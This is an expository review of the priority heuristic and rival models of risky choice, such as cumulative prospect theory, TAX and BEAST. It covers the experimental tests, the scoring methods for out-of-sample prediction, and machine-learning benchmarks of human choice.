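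The priority heuristic applies the same steps to lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose a person can take 5 for certain or a 5% chance of 100. The minimum gains differ by 5, which is less than the aspiration level of 10, and the probabilities of those minimums differ by only 5 points. Neither difference is large enough to settle the choice, so the person compares the maximum gains and gambles for the 100. If the amounts are losses, the first two comparisons are again too close, and the person accepts the sure loss of 5 because it is smaller than 100. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer proved that the rule implies these patterns under certain conditions.

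The rule also predicts preferences that run in a circle, which CPT cannot do because it gives each gamble one fixed value. Amos Tversky found such a pattern in 1969 with five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 29% |
| B | 4.75 | 33% |
| C | 4.50 | 38% |
| D | 4.25 | 42% |
| E | 4.00 | 46% |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 4 or 5 points in probability, so the rule predicts that people will choose the larger prize each time: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But A and E differ by 17 points, so it predicts E over A. Tversky's participants chose the larger prize in 65% to 75% of choices between neighbours, and chose E over A in 63%. The rule correctly predicts the majority choice in nine of the ten possible pairs.

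However, these percentages are averages over participants, and a group's majority preferences can be circular even if no member's preferences are. Birnbaum (2008) reports in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* that circular preferences have been rare when researchers ask the same question twice and use the changed answers to estimate how often people make errors.

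### Four contests

Brandstätter and colleagues then compared the rule with CPT, two other modifications of expected utility theory and ten older heuristics on four published sets of problems. To avoid overfitting, they tested each utility model with parameters taken from a different set of problems. They scored each model by the share of problems in which it predicted what most participants chose.

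The 14 problems from Kahneman and Tversky include the choice between 4,000 and 3,000. Lopes and Oden's 90 problems are pairs of gambles with five outcomes each. The 56 problems from Tversky and Kahneman come from the cash values students put on gambles. If a student valued a gamble worth 95 on average at only 83, for example, the researchers counted this as choosing a certain 95 over the gamble. Ido Erev and colleagues drew the last 100 problems at random.

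| Source of problems | Problems | Priority heuristic | CPT with borrowed parameters | CPT fitted to the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, 1979 | 14 | 100% | 64% | – |
| Lopes and Oden, 1999 | 90 | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 56 | 89% | 79% | 91% |
| Erev and colleagues, 2002 | 100 | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| All | 260 | 87% | 77% | – |

Fitting CPT to the problems raised its score by 12 to 17 points. Averaged over the three sets with fitted scores, fitted CPT matched 93% of the majority choices and the heuristic matched 87%. The heuristic therefore predicted choices better than CPT but did not fit them better, as expected from the argument about variance.

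The CPT scores with borrowed parameters are averages over two or three parameter sets that gave very different results. On the random gambles, CPT scored 89% with one set and 75% with another. On the five-outcome gambles, it tied with the heuristic at 87% when it used Erev's parameters, which cover only gains. Over all the problems, the predictions of CPT with Erev's parameters matched those of the priority heuristic in 89% of cases, but matched those of CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters in only 60%. The gap between the heuristic's 87% and CPT's 77% thus reflects both the form of CPT and the studies that supplied its parameters.

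Minimax is also a simple heuristic, but it predicted only 49% of the majority choices. For gains, the priority heuristic applies the rules of minimax, the least-likely heuristic and maximax in that order, moving to the next only when the gambles differ by less than a set threshold on the current one. It stopped after the first step in 30 of Lopes and Oden's problems, after the second in 48 and after the third in 12, so all three steps contributed to the result.

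Researchers who wanted to test utility models created three of the four problem sets, so the heuristic's developers did not pick problems to suit it. But they already knew how people choose in problems like these when they decided on the order of the reasons. Birnbaum objects that heuristic models have so far described data that predate them, and have not yet predicted the results of a new experiment designed to test them.

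### Gambles the rule leaves out

Brandstätter and colleagues noticed that the rule fails on one type of problem among the random gambles. One choice was between a 74% chance of 88 and an 86% chance of 19. Both gambles have a minimum gain of zero, and the chance of winning nothing is 26% for the first and 14% for the second, so the rule predicts the second. Most participants chose the first, which has about four times the expected value.

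They examined this limit with 450 further problems from Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the expected values varied widely and every minimum gain was zero. They sorted the problems into quarters by the ratio of the larger expected value to the smaller. In the quarter with nearly equal expected values, the heuristic beat every utility model by at least 16 points. Once the ratio exceeded about two to one, the utility models predicted better. In the quarter with the largest ratios, which averaged 5.8, the heuristic predicted only slightly more than half of the majority choices, and expected value did about as well as the best of the more elaborate models.

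Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that the priority heuristic applies to difficult choices, in which the expected values are less than about two to one apart. It therefore makes no prediction for a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of winning more than 7,500, because the gamble's expected value is more than 6,000, over twice the certain amount.

People also need some way of knowing which kind of choice they face. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that they may estimate the expected values, or look for one difference that is much larger than the others. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer think the answer is often obvious without calculation, just as anyone can see that 71 × 11 is more than 18 × 13. In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, Fiedler (2010) asks why people who have a quick way to estimate expected values would not simply use it to choose. He adds that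 when expected values are nearly equal, a bad probability always comes with a good prize, so researchers cannot test whether people would still ignore a reason when it matters a great deal.

The rule also excludes pairs in which one gamble dominates the other. Without this exclusion, it can choose the dominated gamble. Suppose one gamble pays 100 or 95 with equal chances, and the other pays 94 with a probability of 65% and 90 otherwise. The minimum gains differ by 5, less than the aspiration level of 10, so the rule compares their probabilities, 50% and 35%, and chooses the second gamble, even though its best prize is lower than the worst prize of the first. Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang objected in 2008 that any heuristic should handle cases of dominance without difficulty. *One-reason decision making in risky choice?* (Hilbig, 2008) cites this objection and a simulation in which the two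 exclusions left the rule applicable to fewer than half of randomly generated pairs.

### Birnbaum's tickets

Michael Birnbaum co-developed the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX), a utility model that scored 69% in the four contests. TAX treats each line in a gamble's description as a branch with its own weight. Splitting a branch in two increases its total weight, even if the gamble stays the same.

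In an earlier problem of Birnbaum's, which Brandstätter and colleagues list among the limits of their rule, merging equal prizes reversed the majority choice. Participants could draw a marble from an urn with 85 marbles worth $100, 10 worth $50 and 5 more worth $50, or from an urn with 85 worth $100, 10 more worth $100 and 5 worth $7, and 63% chose the second urn. When Birnbaum merged the marbles with equal prizes, so that the choice was between 85 at $100 with 15 at $50 and 95 at $100 with 5 at $7, only 20% chose the second urn. The priority heuristic predicts the first urn both times because its minimum prize is higher.

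Birnbaum's new tests stay within the rule's limits: no gamble in a pair dominates the other, and the expected values are less than two to one apart. He gave 167 students each choice twice. Each gamble consisted of 100 tickets, and the students chose between R and S and, separately, between R′ and S′:

| Gamble | Tickets |
|---|---|
| R | 60 at $92, 10 at $90, 30 at $7 |
| S | 80 at $66, 10 at $8, 10 at $7 |
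| R′ | 70 at $92, 20 at $8, 10 at $7 |
| S′ | 70 at $66, 10 at $63, 20 at $7 |

The lowest prize is always $7, so the priority heuristic predicts that people will choose the gamble with the lower chance of paying $7. It therefore predicts that they will choose S, where that chance is 10% compared with 30% for the alternative, and R′, where it is 10% compared with 20%.

Every version of CPT implies that anyone who prefers R to S also prefers R′ to S′. R′ is better than R because it is the same gamble with 20 tickets raised from $7 to $8 and 10 raised from $90 to $92. S is better than S′ for a similar reason.

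TAX predicts the excluded combination, R and S′. The high prizes in those gambles come in two branches, which makes them more attractive, whereas in S and R′ it is the low prizes that come in two branches.

Allowing for mistakes in responding, Birnbaum estimated that 62% of the students truly preferred R and S′, while 5% had the preferences that the priority heuristic predicts. In three similar tests, he estimated that 36% to 44% truly preferred the combination that TAX predicts and at most 13% the one that the heuristic predicts. CPT also fails here, so the result does not favor it over the heuristic.

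His other test compares a risky gamble that pays $100 or $5 with a safe one that pays $50 or $20, and the probability of the better prize is the same in both. The minimum gains differ by $15, which is above the aspiration level of $10, so the priority heuristic always chooses the safe gamble. If the aspiration level were above $15, the heuristic would always choose the risky one, because the probabilities are the same and only the maximum gains would be left to compare. The choice therefore cannot depend on the probability, whatever the aspiration level. CPT's predictions below use the median parameters.

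| Chance of the better prize | Prefer $50/$20 to $100/$5 | CPT predicts | Prefer $70/$20 to $100/$5 | CPT predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | risky | 29% | risky |
| 70% | 41% | risky | 59% | risky |
| 50% | 66% | risky | 70% | risky |
| 30% | 83% | risky | 85% | safe |
| 10% | 87% | safe | 84% | safe |

The preference for the safe gamble rises steeply as the good prize becomes less likely. CPT predicts such a change, although with these parameters it comes too late. The heuristic cannot account for this pattern, which is the main one in the data. Yet it predicts the majority choice, the measure used in the four contests, in seven of the ten cases, while CPT does so in six. Scoring by majority choices can therefore hide a failure that is clear when only one thing changes from problem to problem.

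According to Birnbaum, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied to his earlier criticism by suggesting that features of his problems may have led people to use other heuristics. People might round and merge similar outcomes before applying the priority heuristic, or first check whether clear differences favour only one of the gambles. Birnbaum worked out that this check decides nothing in his new problems, because clear differences favour both gambles in each pair. Rounding and merging predicts that people will choose S and S′, which only 4% of the students truly preferred.

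### One reason or several?

Benjamin Hilbig tested the claim that people ignore all the other reasons once one of them has decided. Consider this pair:

- a 40% chance of 4,000, otherwise 1,200
- a 50% chance of 3,150, otherwise 950

The priority heuristic chooses the second gamble, because the minimum gains differ by less than 500 and the second gamble is 10 percentage points less likely to yield its minimum. But the first gamble has the better minimum, the better maximum and the higher expected value. In other pairs, some or all of these three attributes favor the gamble the heuristic chooses. If people decide on one reason, the number of other reasons favoring the same gamble should not affect their choices.

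Hilbig gave 41 students 36 pairs, all within the rule's limits. Overall, 63% of their choices matched the heuristic.

| Other reasons that agree with the heuristic | Choices matching it | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9.1 seconds |
| One | 39% | 9.9 seconds |
| Two | 96% | 8.1 seconds |
| Three | 96% | 7.7 seconds |

The students mostly chose against the heuristic when the other reasons opposed it, and they took longest when the reasons were evenly divided. Hilbig also considered whether each student followed a similar rule with a different order of reasons. The original order best described only one student, while 19 of the 41 were closest to a rule that looks at probabilities first. Even with the best order for each student, agreement ranged from 27% with no supporting reasons to 96% with three. He cautions that he fitted these orders after the fact, so the support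 was no longer balanced across problems.

Klaus Fiedler tested the rule's thresholds in an experiment with 50 students. The gambles' minimum outcomes differed by either a seventh of the largest prize, which is above the rule's threshold of a tenth, or a fourteenth, which is below it. When they differed by a seventh, the rule predicts that people will choose the safer gamble whatever the probabilities are. Yet students chose the riskier gamble 61% of the time when the probabilities of the minimum outcomes differed by about 5 percentage points, and 88% of the time when they differed by about 40.

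One of his pairs offered a choice between a 55% chance of 63, otherwise 25, and a 15% chance of 46, otherwise 34. The minimums differ by 9, which exceeds the aspiration level of 5, so the rule predicts that people will choose the second gamble. But 96% of the students who saw the pair chose the first, although the expected values, 45.9 and 35.8, are well within the range where the rule is meant to apply. The rule matched 52.6% of choices over all the problems and 52.9% on problems whose expected values differed by a factor of 1.2 or less. The students' choices agreed considerably, so carelessness does not explain the rule's low scores.

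Neither experiment was designed to test a rival model, and the heuristic's defenders base their reply on this. They argue that every precise model deviates from the data, so the test is whether another model deviates less. That is a fair demand when the errors are small, but a rule that predicts 4% of choices correctly in a problem it covers does worse than random guessing.

### What people look at

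If people follow the heuristic, they should take longer to choose when they have to check more reasons. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students choosing between gambles. For two-outcome gambles, the median time was 9.3 seconds when the heuristic stops after one reason and 10.1 seconds when it needs three. For five-outcome gambles, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. They also found larger majorities when the heuristic stops early, averaging 75% after one reason and 54% after three in Lopes and Oden's problems. Both results fit the heuristic, but a large difference in the minimum gains also makes a choice easier for someone who weighs all the outcomes and probabilities.

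In 2008, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tested the priority heuristic's search steps by recording which payoffs and probabilities people looked up. Of their 28 tests, 11 matched the heuristic's predictions, 3 showed the opposite, and 14 showed no significant difference. They concluded that the heuristic fails to predict major features of how people acquire information.

In the same year, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch tested the heuristic against CPT. Their participants searched mostly within one gamble at a time, as people who multiply and add would. Hilbig cites their study and Birnbaum's work as evidence that utility models are likely to predict choices better when the models make clearly different predictions for the gambles and researchers can fit the parameters. Fiedler cites a later study by Ayal and Hochman, in which models that combine all the information better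 predicted decision times and choices.

Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), a team of four that included the heuristic's three inventors, responded with their own comparison in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*. They argue that the earlier displays may have encouraged people to search within gambles, because some drew a line between the two gambles or grouped each outcome with its probability. They also point out that one prediction Johnson and colleagues tested does not follow from the heuristic.

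In their first experiment, 40 students opened boxes in Mouselab to compare 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. If people multiply and add, about 14% of their moves between boxes should go from one gamble to the other on the same reason. The priority heuristic predicts 25% to 33%, depending on how many reasons it needs, and the observed figure was 23% to 26%. But the heuristic also predicts that people open more boxes when they need more reasons, and they opened slightly fewer, 13.2 when one reason was enough and 11.9 when all three were necessary. The heuristic correctly predicted 62.6% of individual choices, and cumulative prospect theory, with borrowed parameters, predicted 58.9%.

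The second experiment used pairs for which CPT and the heuristic predict opposite choices. Another 40 students made choices in 24 difficult problems, where the expected values were close together, and 24 easy ones, where one expected value was five to six times the other.

| Problems | Priority heuristic | CPT |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 61.7% | 37.9% |
| Easy | 24.5% | 74.9% |

Pachur and colleagues conclude that people seem to rely more on the priority heuristic when a choice is difficult and to weigh the information more when the choice is easy. The search data partly support this, since students moved more often between gambles in difficult problems. But which boxes they opened most often depended on how different the gambles were on each reason, and hardly differed between easy and difficult problems.

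The result for difficult problems is the strongest evidence for the heuristic since the original contests, but it tests only part of the rule. Every minimum outcome was zero, so the heuristic's prediction always depended on its second reason, and always taking the better chance of winning, or the lower chance of losing, would have led to the same choices. CPT made the same predictions as expected value in every problem. The experiment therefore shows that when expected values are close, most people prefer the better odds to a slightly higher expected value. A CPT model with parameters estimated from the same people might also predict this. Pachur and colleagues cite a study by Glöckner and Pachur in which CPT predicted individual choices better than the heuristic.

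### What would settle the rest

The priority heuristic does not hold up as a general account of how people choose between gambles. In experiments by Birnbaum, Hilbig and Fiedler, it failed on problems that meet its own conditions, and the failures followed patterns that its thresholds cannot produce. CPT's failure in the ticket experiment is not evidence for the heuristic, because TAX predicted the same choices correctly. It remains an open question whether some people decide some close choices on a single reason instead of weighing them all.

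Researchers could test this claim by looking for the sudden changes in choice that thresholds imply. Suppose people choose between a 40% chance of 4,000 and a 50% chance of 3,000. The chances of winning nothing differ by exactly 10 points, which meets the rule's threshold, so a user of the rule chooses the 3,000 gamble. If the experimenter lowers the 50% to 49%, the same person should switch to the 4,000 gamble. CPT with the median parameters values the 4,000 gamble at 547 and the 3,000 gamble at 483, and lowering the probability by one point barely changes the second value. People who weigh outcomes against probabilities might prefer either gamble, but few of them should switch.

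The rule's first step needs gambles with minimum gains above zero. Suppose the choice is between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise 2,400. The minimum gains differ by 600, more than the aspiration level of 500, so the rule predicts the sure sum. If the gamble's lower outcome is 2,600 instead, the difference falls below 500, and the rule predicts the gamble because its minimum gain is much less likely than that of the sure option. CPT predicts the gamble in both cases. Neither pair involves dominance, and the ratio of expected values in each is well under two to one.

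To rule out the reply that people had used a different heuristic, the researchers would have to specify beforehand which problems call for the priority heuristic. They would also have to give each person the same problems several times, because individual choices are unreliable. When Pachur and colleagues repeated some problems after about 45 minutes, on paper instead of on a screen, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.26.

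## What makes an out-of-sample comparison fair?

The priority heuristic predicted 87% of majority choices in the 2006 contests and 62.6% of individual choices in the Mouselab experiment of 2013. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Anyone who tests a heuristic against a utility model also has to decide where the parameters come from, how often to assume that a person following a rule makes mistakes, which score to use and which gambles to include, and each of these decisions can change which one predicts better.

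### Majorities and individuals

Suppose 60% of participants choose option A in each problem of a test. A rule that always predicts A matches the majority choice in 100% of the problems but matches only 60% of individual choices. No rule that makes the same prediction for everyone can match more of the individual choices.

Predictive accuracy has a similar ceiling in real data. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports how 20 students at the Technion in Israel each chose between a sure amount and a gamble in 60 problems. A forecaster who knew the majority choice in each problem and predicted it for every student would get about 74% of the individual choices right.

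The students made these choices in 2008, two years after the priority heuristic appeared, so the data can serve as a new test of it. In 38 of the problems, the outcomes are all gains or all losses and neither option dominates. The students split evenly on two of these, which leaves 36 problems with a majority choice. The table compares the heuristic, with its one-tenth threshold unrounded, with CPT at Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

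| Prediction for every student | Majorities matched, of 36 | Individual choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Priority heuristic | 34 | 72.0% |
| CPT, median parameters | 32 | 70.9% |
| The majority choice itself | 36 | 72.5% |

The heuristic performs better, but the two models disagree on only 2 of the 38 problems, and in one of those, CPT assigns the options values within 0.2% of each other. A sample like this can show that both models predict choices in such problems well, but it can hardly show which is better.

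Tversky's five gambles already raised the possibility that a majority has a set of preferences that none of its members holds. Suppose one third of a group chooses B, A, A in three problems, another third A, B, A and the rest A, A, B. The majority chooses A each time, although nobody does. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences*, call it highly problematic to estimate models from pooled choices when individuals differ, because it can lead to wrong parameters and the wrong model. When they allowed for different types of people, they found that in simple gambles some used CPT and others responded to the average, spread and asymmetry of the payoffs. For more complex gambles that participants read about, they classified everyone as a CPT user.

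### Giving a fixed rule an error rate

People make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. In one of the Technion problems, the sure amount was 9.2 and the gamble paid at least 9.6, yet a quarter of the students took the sure amount. A heuristic that predicts only which option people will choose does not predict how often they make such mistakes.

The priority heuristic names a choice but not how many people will make it, which matters when a test scores predicted shares. Entrants in the competition had to predict what proportion of students would take each gamble. Taken literally, the heuristic predicts 0% or 100%, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on the 38 problems is 31 percentage points. Predicting 50% for every problem gives an error of only 26 points. If the modeller assumes that 72% of students choose what the heuristic names, its error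 falls to 14 points, though the rule itself is unchanged. That 72% comes from the same answers, so a strict test would estimate it on other problems first.

Utility models usually get an error rate from softmax, so comparing them with a heuristic that has no error rate favours CPT. A modeller could also let the heuristic's error rate grow with the number of reasons it needs, since majorities in Lopes and Oden's problems were larger when it needed only one. This would add parameters to the heuristic and so weaken its appeal as a parameter-free model.

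### Scores that reward overconfidence

Percent correct ignores how confident a forecast was. Take a person who chooses A 60% of the time, and four forecasters who differ only in the probability they give to A:

| Forecast for A | Choices predicted correctly | Average probability given to the actual choice | Average squared error | Deviance per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.39 |
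| 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.40 | infinite |

Deviance is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, summed over all choices. It is a form of log loss, and lower is better. Both squared error and deviance are best for the forecaster who gives the true 60%. The average probability in the third column rewards exaggeration. If the true rate is q and the forecast is p, it equals

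qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

which keeps rising with p whenever q is above one half. At the other extreme, deviance punishes a single confident mistake without limit, so a rule without an error rate gets an infinite score as soon as one person departs from it.

Correlation is a popular score, but it doesn't measure how close predictions are to the observed values. Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, report that prediction tournaments measure success by correlation, and that the variance explained has risen from about 70% to more than 90%. But a model that predicts 51% where the true share is 60%, and 53% where it is 80%, can correlate perfectly with the data while being badly wrong about both. Explaining 90% of the variation in group shares also doesn't mean predicting 90% of any individual's choices.

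### Borrowed, shared and personal parameters

In the 2006 contests, CPT had to use parameters estimated from other people's choices on other problems. Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, tested whether CPT does better with parameters estimated for each person. They gave 64 people 138 choices between two-outcome gambles in each of two sessions, a week apart. Thirty-eight problems appeared in both sessions, and the other 100 came equally from three published sets. Outcomes ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200, and participants received a payment based on one of the gambles they had chosen.

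People's fitted parameters from one session correlated with those from the other. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with parameters fitted to each person predicted individual choices better than CPT with fixed parameters, expected value or the heuristics. So people differ in stable ways, and a model fitted to these differences can predict choices better than any model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

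The result holds for a forecaster who already has 138 choices from a person and wants to predict more choices of the same kind. It does not cover predictions about new people or unfamiliar gambles. A parameter-free heuristic also cannot be fitted to the first session. To treat heuristics equivalently, one would find the rule, or mixture of rules, that best fits each person's choices in the first session and test it in the second.

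With fewer choices per person, separate estimates become unreliable, for the same reason that Ben's forecasts were poor after five choices. Hierarchical estimation works more like Carla's method, but its prior comes from the other participants. It estimates how the parameters vary across the group while pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. The pull is strongest when the person's choices are uninformative or their estimate is extreme.

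Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, reanalysed the same two sessions with both methods, fitting CPT and Birnbaum's TAX model to the first session and predicting the second. For CPT, hierarchical estimation lowered the average deviance from 149 to 141, where pure guessing would give 191. A forecaster who always gave the actual choice a probability of about 60% would also get a deviance of 141 over the 138 choices. Both methods gave the actual choices practically the same average probability.

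When the researchers predicted each person's choices from the group's parameters, the two scores favored different estimation methods, so the choice of score could decide which method looked better. For TAX, separate estimates averaged over the group had a deviance of 209, worse than guessing, compared with 151 for hierarchical estimation. But the separate estimates gave the actual choices a probability 4.5 percentage points higher on average. They had a larger softmax parameter θ, which made their forecasts more extreme, so they were usually right but occasionally very wrong.

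When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only 14 of each person's first-session choices, hierarchical estimation was also about 4% ahead on the average probability. They also found that θ and the exponent α trade off in CPT, with a correlation of −0.92 in the group-level estimates, because doubling every value and halving θ leaves every predicted choice the same. A person's estimated α can therefore shift from one study to another even if their choices stay the same.

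Researchers must also decide which version of CPT to test. *Cumulative prospect theory's functional menagerie* (2006) compares 256 versions, built from different value functions, weighting functions and choice rules. The best function for one part depends on the functions used for the others. The version that predicted best combined a power value function, Drazen Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logit choice rule. A heuristic that beats one version of CPT may not beat the others, and choosing the best of 256 versions on the same data used for the comparison favours CPT.

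### Who picks the problems?

A researcher who knows where a rival model fails can fill a test with those cases. Prediction competitions try to prevent this by drawing the problems at random and keeping the results secret. For their competition, Erev and colleagues used the same algorithm to generate 60 problems for estimation and 60 for the test. They published the results for the estimation problems and invited anyone to submit a computer program with fixed parameters, and fourteen teams entered. They ran the test sessions before the deadline but did not look at the results until the day after it.

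In this tournament, a stochastic variant of prospect theory made the best predictions for described gambles. For gambles that people learned about by drawing samples, the best models assumed that people rely on a few remembered outcomes. A model that predicts well in one setting may not do so in another. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig note that an instance-based learning model that had been successful in the tournament predicted significantly worse than CPT in four other data sets.

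Randomly generated problems also reflect design choices. The algorithm drew each sure amount from a distribution centred on the gamble's expected value. The two options therefore tended to have similar expected values, which made expected value a weak predictor and favoured the priority heuristic. About a third of the problems had a rare good outcome and another third a rare bad one, so models that handle rare events had an advantage.

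A second competition followed in 2015, with gambles that people read about, gambles with unknown probabilities and gambles repeated with feedback. *Raw data for CPC2015* (2017) contains more than 330,000 choices. The organisers supplied their own model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), as a baseline. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, 2016) presents the analysis behind it, which covers 14 known anomalies that researchers had explained with separate models.

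BEAST predicts that a person prefers A to B if

[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + error > 0

EV is the expected value, and ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. The person draws each of these outcomes using one of four sampling tools. The unbiased tool draws outcomes with their stated probabilities, and the uniform tool treats all outcomes as equally likely. The sign tool records only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and the pessimistic tool takes the worst outcome if certain conditions hold.

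In Kahneman and Tversky's choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000, the expected values favour the gamble by 200. The uniform tool values the gamble at 2,000 on average, the pessimistic tool values it at zero, and the sign tool favours the sure option because only that option always wins. All three therefore favour the sure 3,000. When the choice is between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, the worst outcome is zero for both gambles, so the pessimistic tool favours neither. The uniform tool now favours the 4,000 by 2,000 to 1,500, as the expected values do, and only the sign tool slightly favours the 3,000. BEAST can thus reproduce the reversal without a weighting function.

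Three of the four tools in BEAST closely resemble heuristics. The uniform tool comes from a rule that ignores probabilities, the sign tool from one that ignores amounts, and the pessimistic tool is minimax with conditions taken from the priority heuristic. BEAST combines these tools with expected value instead of choosing one.

Variants of BEAST took the first 13 places among the 25 submissions. The winner's typical error on the new problems was 9 percentage points, compared with 11 for the best entry that was not a BEAST variant. One purely statistical entry clearly overfit the estimation data, with an error of at most half a point there and 16 points on the new problems.

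### Fifty-eight models and two latecomers

In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 published models on 19 existing data sets and got a different result. A version of CPT with Prelec's functions predicted best, and all the leading models transformed both payoffs and probabilities. Minimax and the priority heuristic transform neither, so such rules were not among the leaders. They left out BEAST because its choice probabilities have no formula and must be simulated.

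Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, repeated the comparison with BEAST included. They dropped four data sets. In three, the problem numbers in the raw data did not match the published ones. In the fourth, participants faced many problems twice, so the same problem appeared in both the training and the test data, and a model could score well by reproducing the earlier answer. The remaining 15 sets contained 1,565 problems. For each person, they fitted the models to nine tenths of the choices and predicted the rest.

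They also added AdaBEAST, which drops the separate expected-value term and estimates how often people use each tool. Their results depend on whom and what the models had to predict:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known people, gambles with gains and losses | CPT first, AdaBEAST fifth |
| Known people, gambles with gains only | CPT first, AdaBEAST tenth |
| Known people, the two data sets with only random problems | AdaBEAST ahead of all 58 models |
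| New people, gambles with gains and losses | CPT, BEAST and AdaBEAST the top three, no significant difference |
| New people, gambles with gains only | Salience theory first, AdaBEAST not significantly behind |

CPT gained most when the person was known and when researchers had constructed the problems to bring out particular effects. Agassi and Plonsky conclude that good forecasts do not require nonlinear transformations of payoffs and probabilities. But Plonsky helped develop BEAST, and the two created AdaBEAST for this comparison. Cross-validation protects against overfitted parameters, but it does not protect against choosing a model form to suit the data sets.

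In these results, heuristics do badly as complete models of risky choice, and Pachur and colleagues also found little support for any specific heuristic when they reviewed earlier tests. Heuristics do well as parts of a larger model such as BEAST, which departs from expected value largely because it uses tools that ignore some of the information.

### How much is there to predict?

A model with a typical error of 14 points may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how predictable the choices are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a scale:

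completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model scores 0 if it predicts no better than the baseline, which is a naive forecast. It scores 1 if it reaches the lowest achievable error, which is the error that remains when a forecaster uses the available information as well as possible.

For example, on the 38 Technion problems, predicting 50% every time gives an average squared error of 0.068, and the priority heuristic with its 72% gives 0.020. Even predicting the true share among all such students would give an error of about 0.010, because the share among 20 of them varies by chance. The heuristic's completeness is therefore about 0.048/0.059, or 82%. This figure would fall with a better baseline, and it applies only to these problems.

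High completeness is less impressive if the model could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* by fitting models to artificial data, generated at random subject only to basic requirements such as respect for dominance. Ideally, a model fits real data well but is restrictive, meaning that it fits the artificial data badly. In their tests of how people value simple gambles, CPT fitted the real data well but was very flexible, in line with its ability to imitate both minimax and maximax. A heuristic with fixed thresholds is about as restrictive as a model can be, because it makes the same predictions whatever the data.

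In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues define a model's transfer error as its error on data from a new domain, such as a different group of people or a different set of lotteries. Machine-learning algorithms predicted the values people put on gambles better than standard economic models did when estimated and tested on the same domain, but the economic models did better across domains. Predicting a held-out tenth of the problems from one experiment is therefore an easier test than predicting the next experiment.

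### Machine learning as a ceiling

The completeness formula requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error. A flexible learning algorithm can provide one if there are enough data. The difference between its error and a simple model's error then shows how much regularity the simple model misses.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used a data set of about 13,000 gamble problems to train neural networks under different restrictions. Some networks could learn any utility function but had to multiply it by plain probabilities, as in expected utility theory, while others could also learn a weighting function. The most accurate networks let the value of one gamble depend on the other. This counts against any model that gives each gamble one fixed value, including CPT. The researchers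 then built a simpler model that was nearly as accurate as these networks. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles determines how much each contributes. Its parts come from utility models, but it shares with research on heuristics the idea that people treat different problems differently.

Flexible algorithms on their own do not always give the most accurate predictions possible. In the 2018 competition, which had 270 problems, seven entries combined machine learning with behavioural theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports that all seven gave the algorithm both features derived from theory and the predictions of a behavioural model. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky describe one such combination, BEAST-GB, as the current standard for numerical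 gambles. It still predicted better than OpenAI's language model GPT-4o after they trained GPT-4o on 935 problems from Peterson and colleagues' data set.

The order reversed when the gambles were described without numbers. In 1,000 problems, a language model had described each option in words, for example as an option for risk-takers who enjoy the chance of a larger gain. A rule with a threshold of one tenth of the largest prize cannot be applied to such descriptions. About 31 people answered each problem. GPT-4o, trained on part of the data, outperformed the methods that used behavioural theory. It predicted the share of people choosing each option with a typical error of 11 points and named the majority choice in 87% of the held-out problems. With 31 people per problem, chance alone moves an evenly split share by about 9 points, so little of the remaining error may be avoidable.

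### Centaur and its rule for four experts

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a ceiling to many kinds of experiment. It presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised cognitive models did.

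The test on new people is less strict than it sounds, because Centaur receives a participant's earlier answers in a session before it predicts the next one. Someone who tends to repeat the same button becomes easier to predict as the session goes on. A fixed heuristic does not use this information, so part of Centaur's advantage comes from access to the person's past choices, not from a better account of how people weigh their options.

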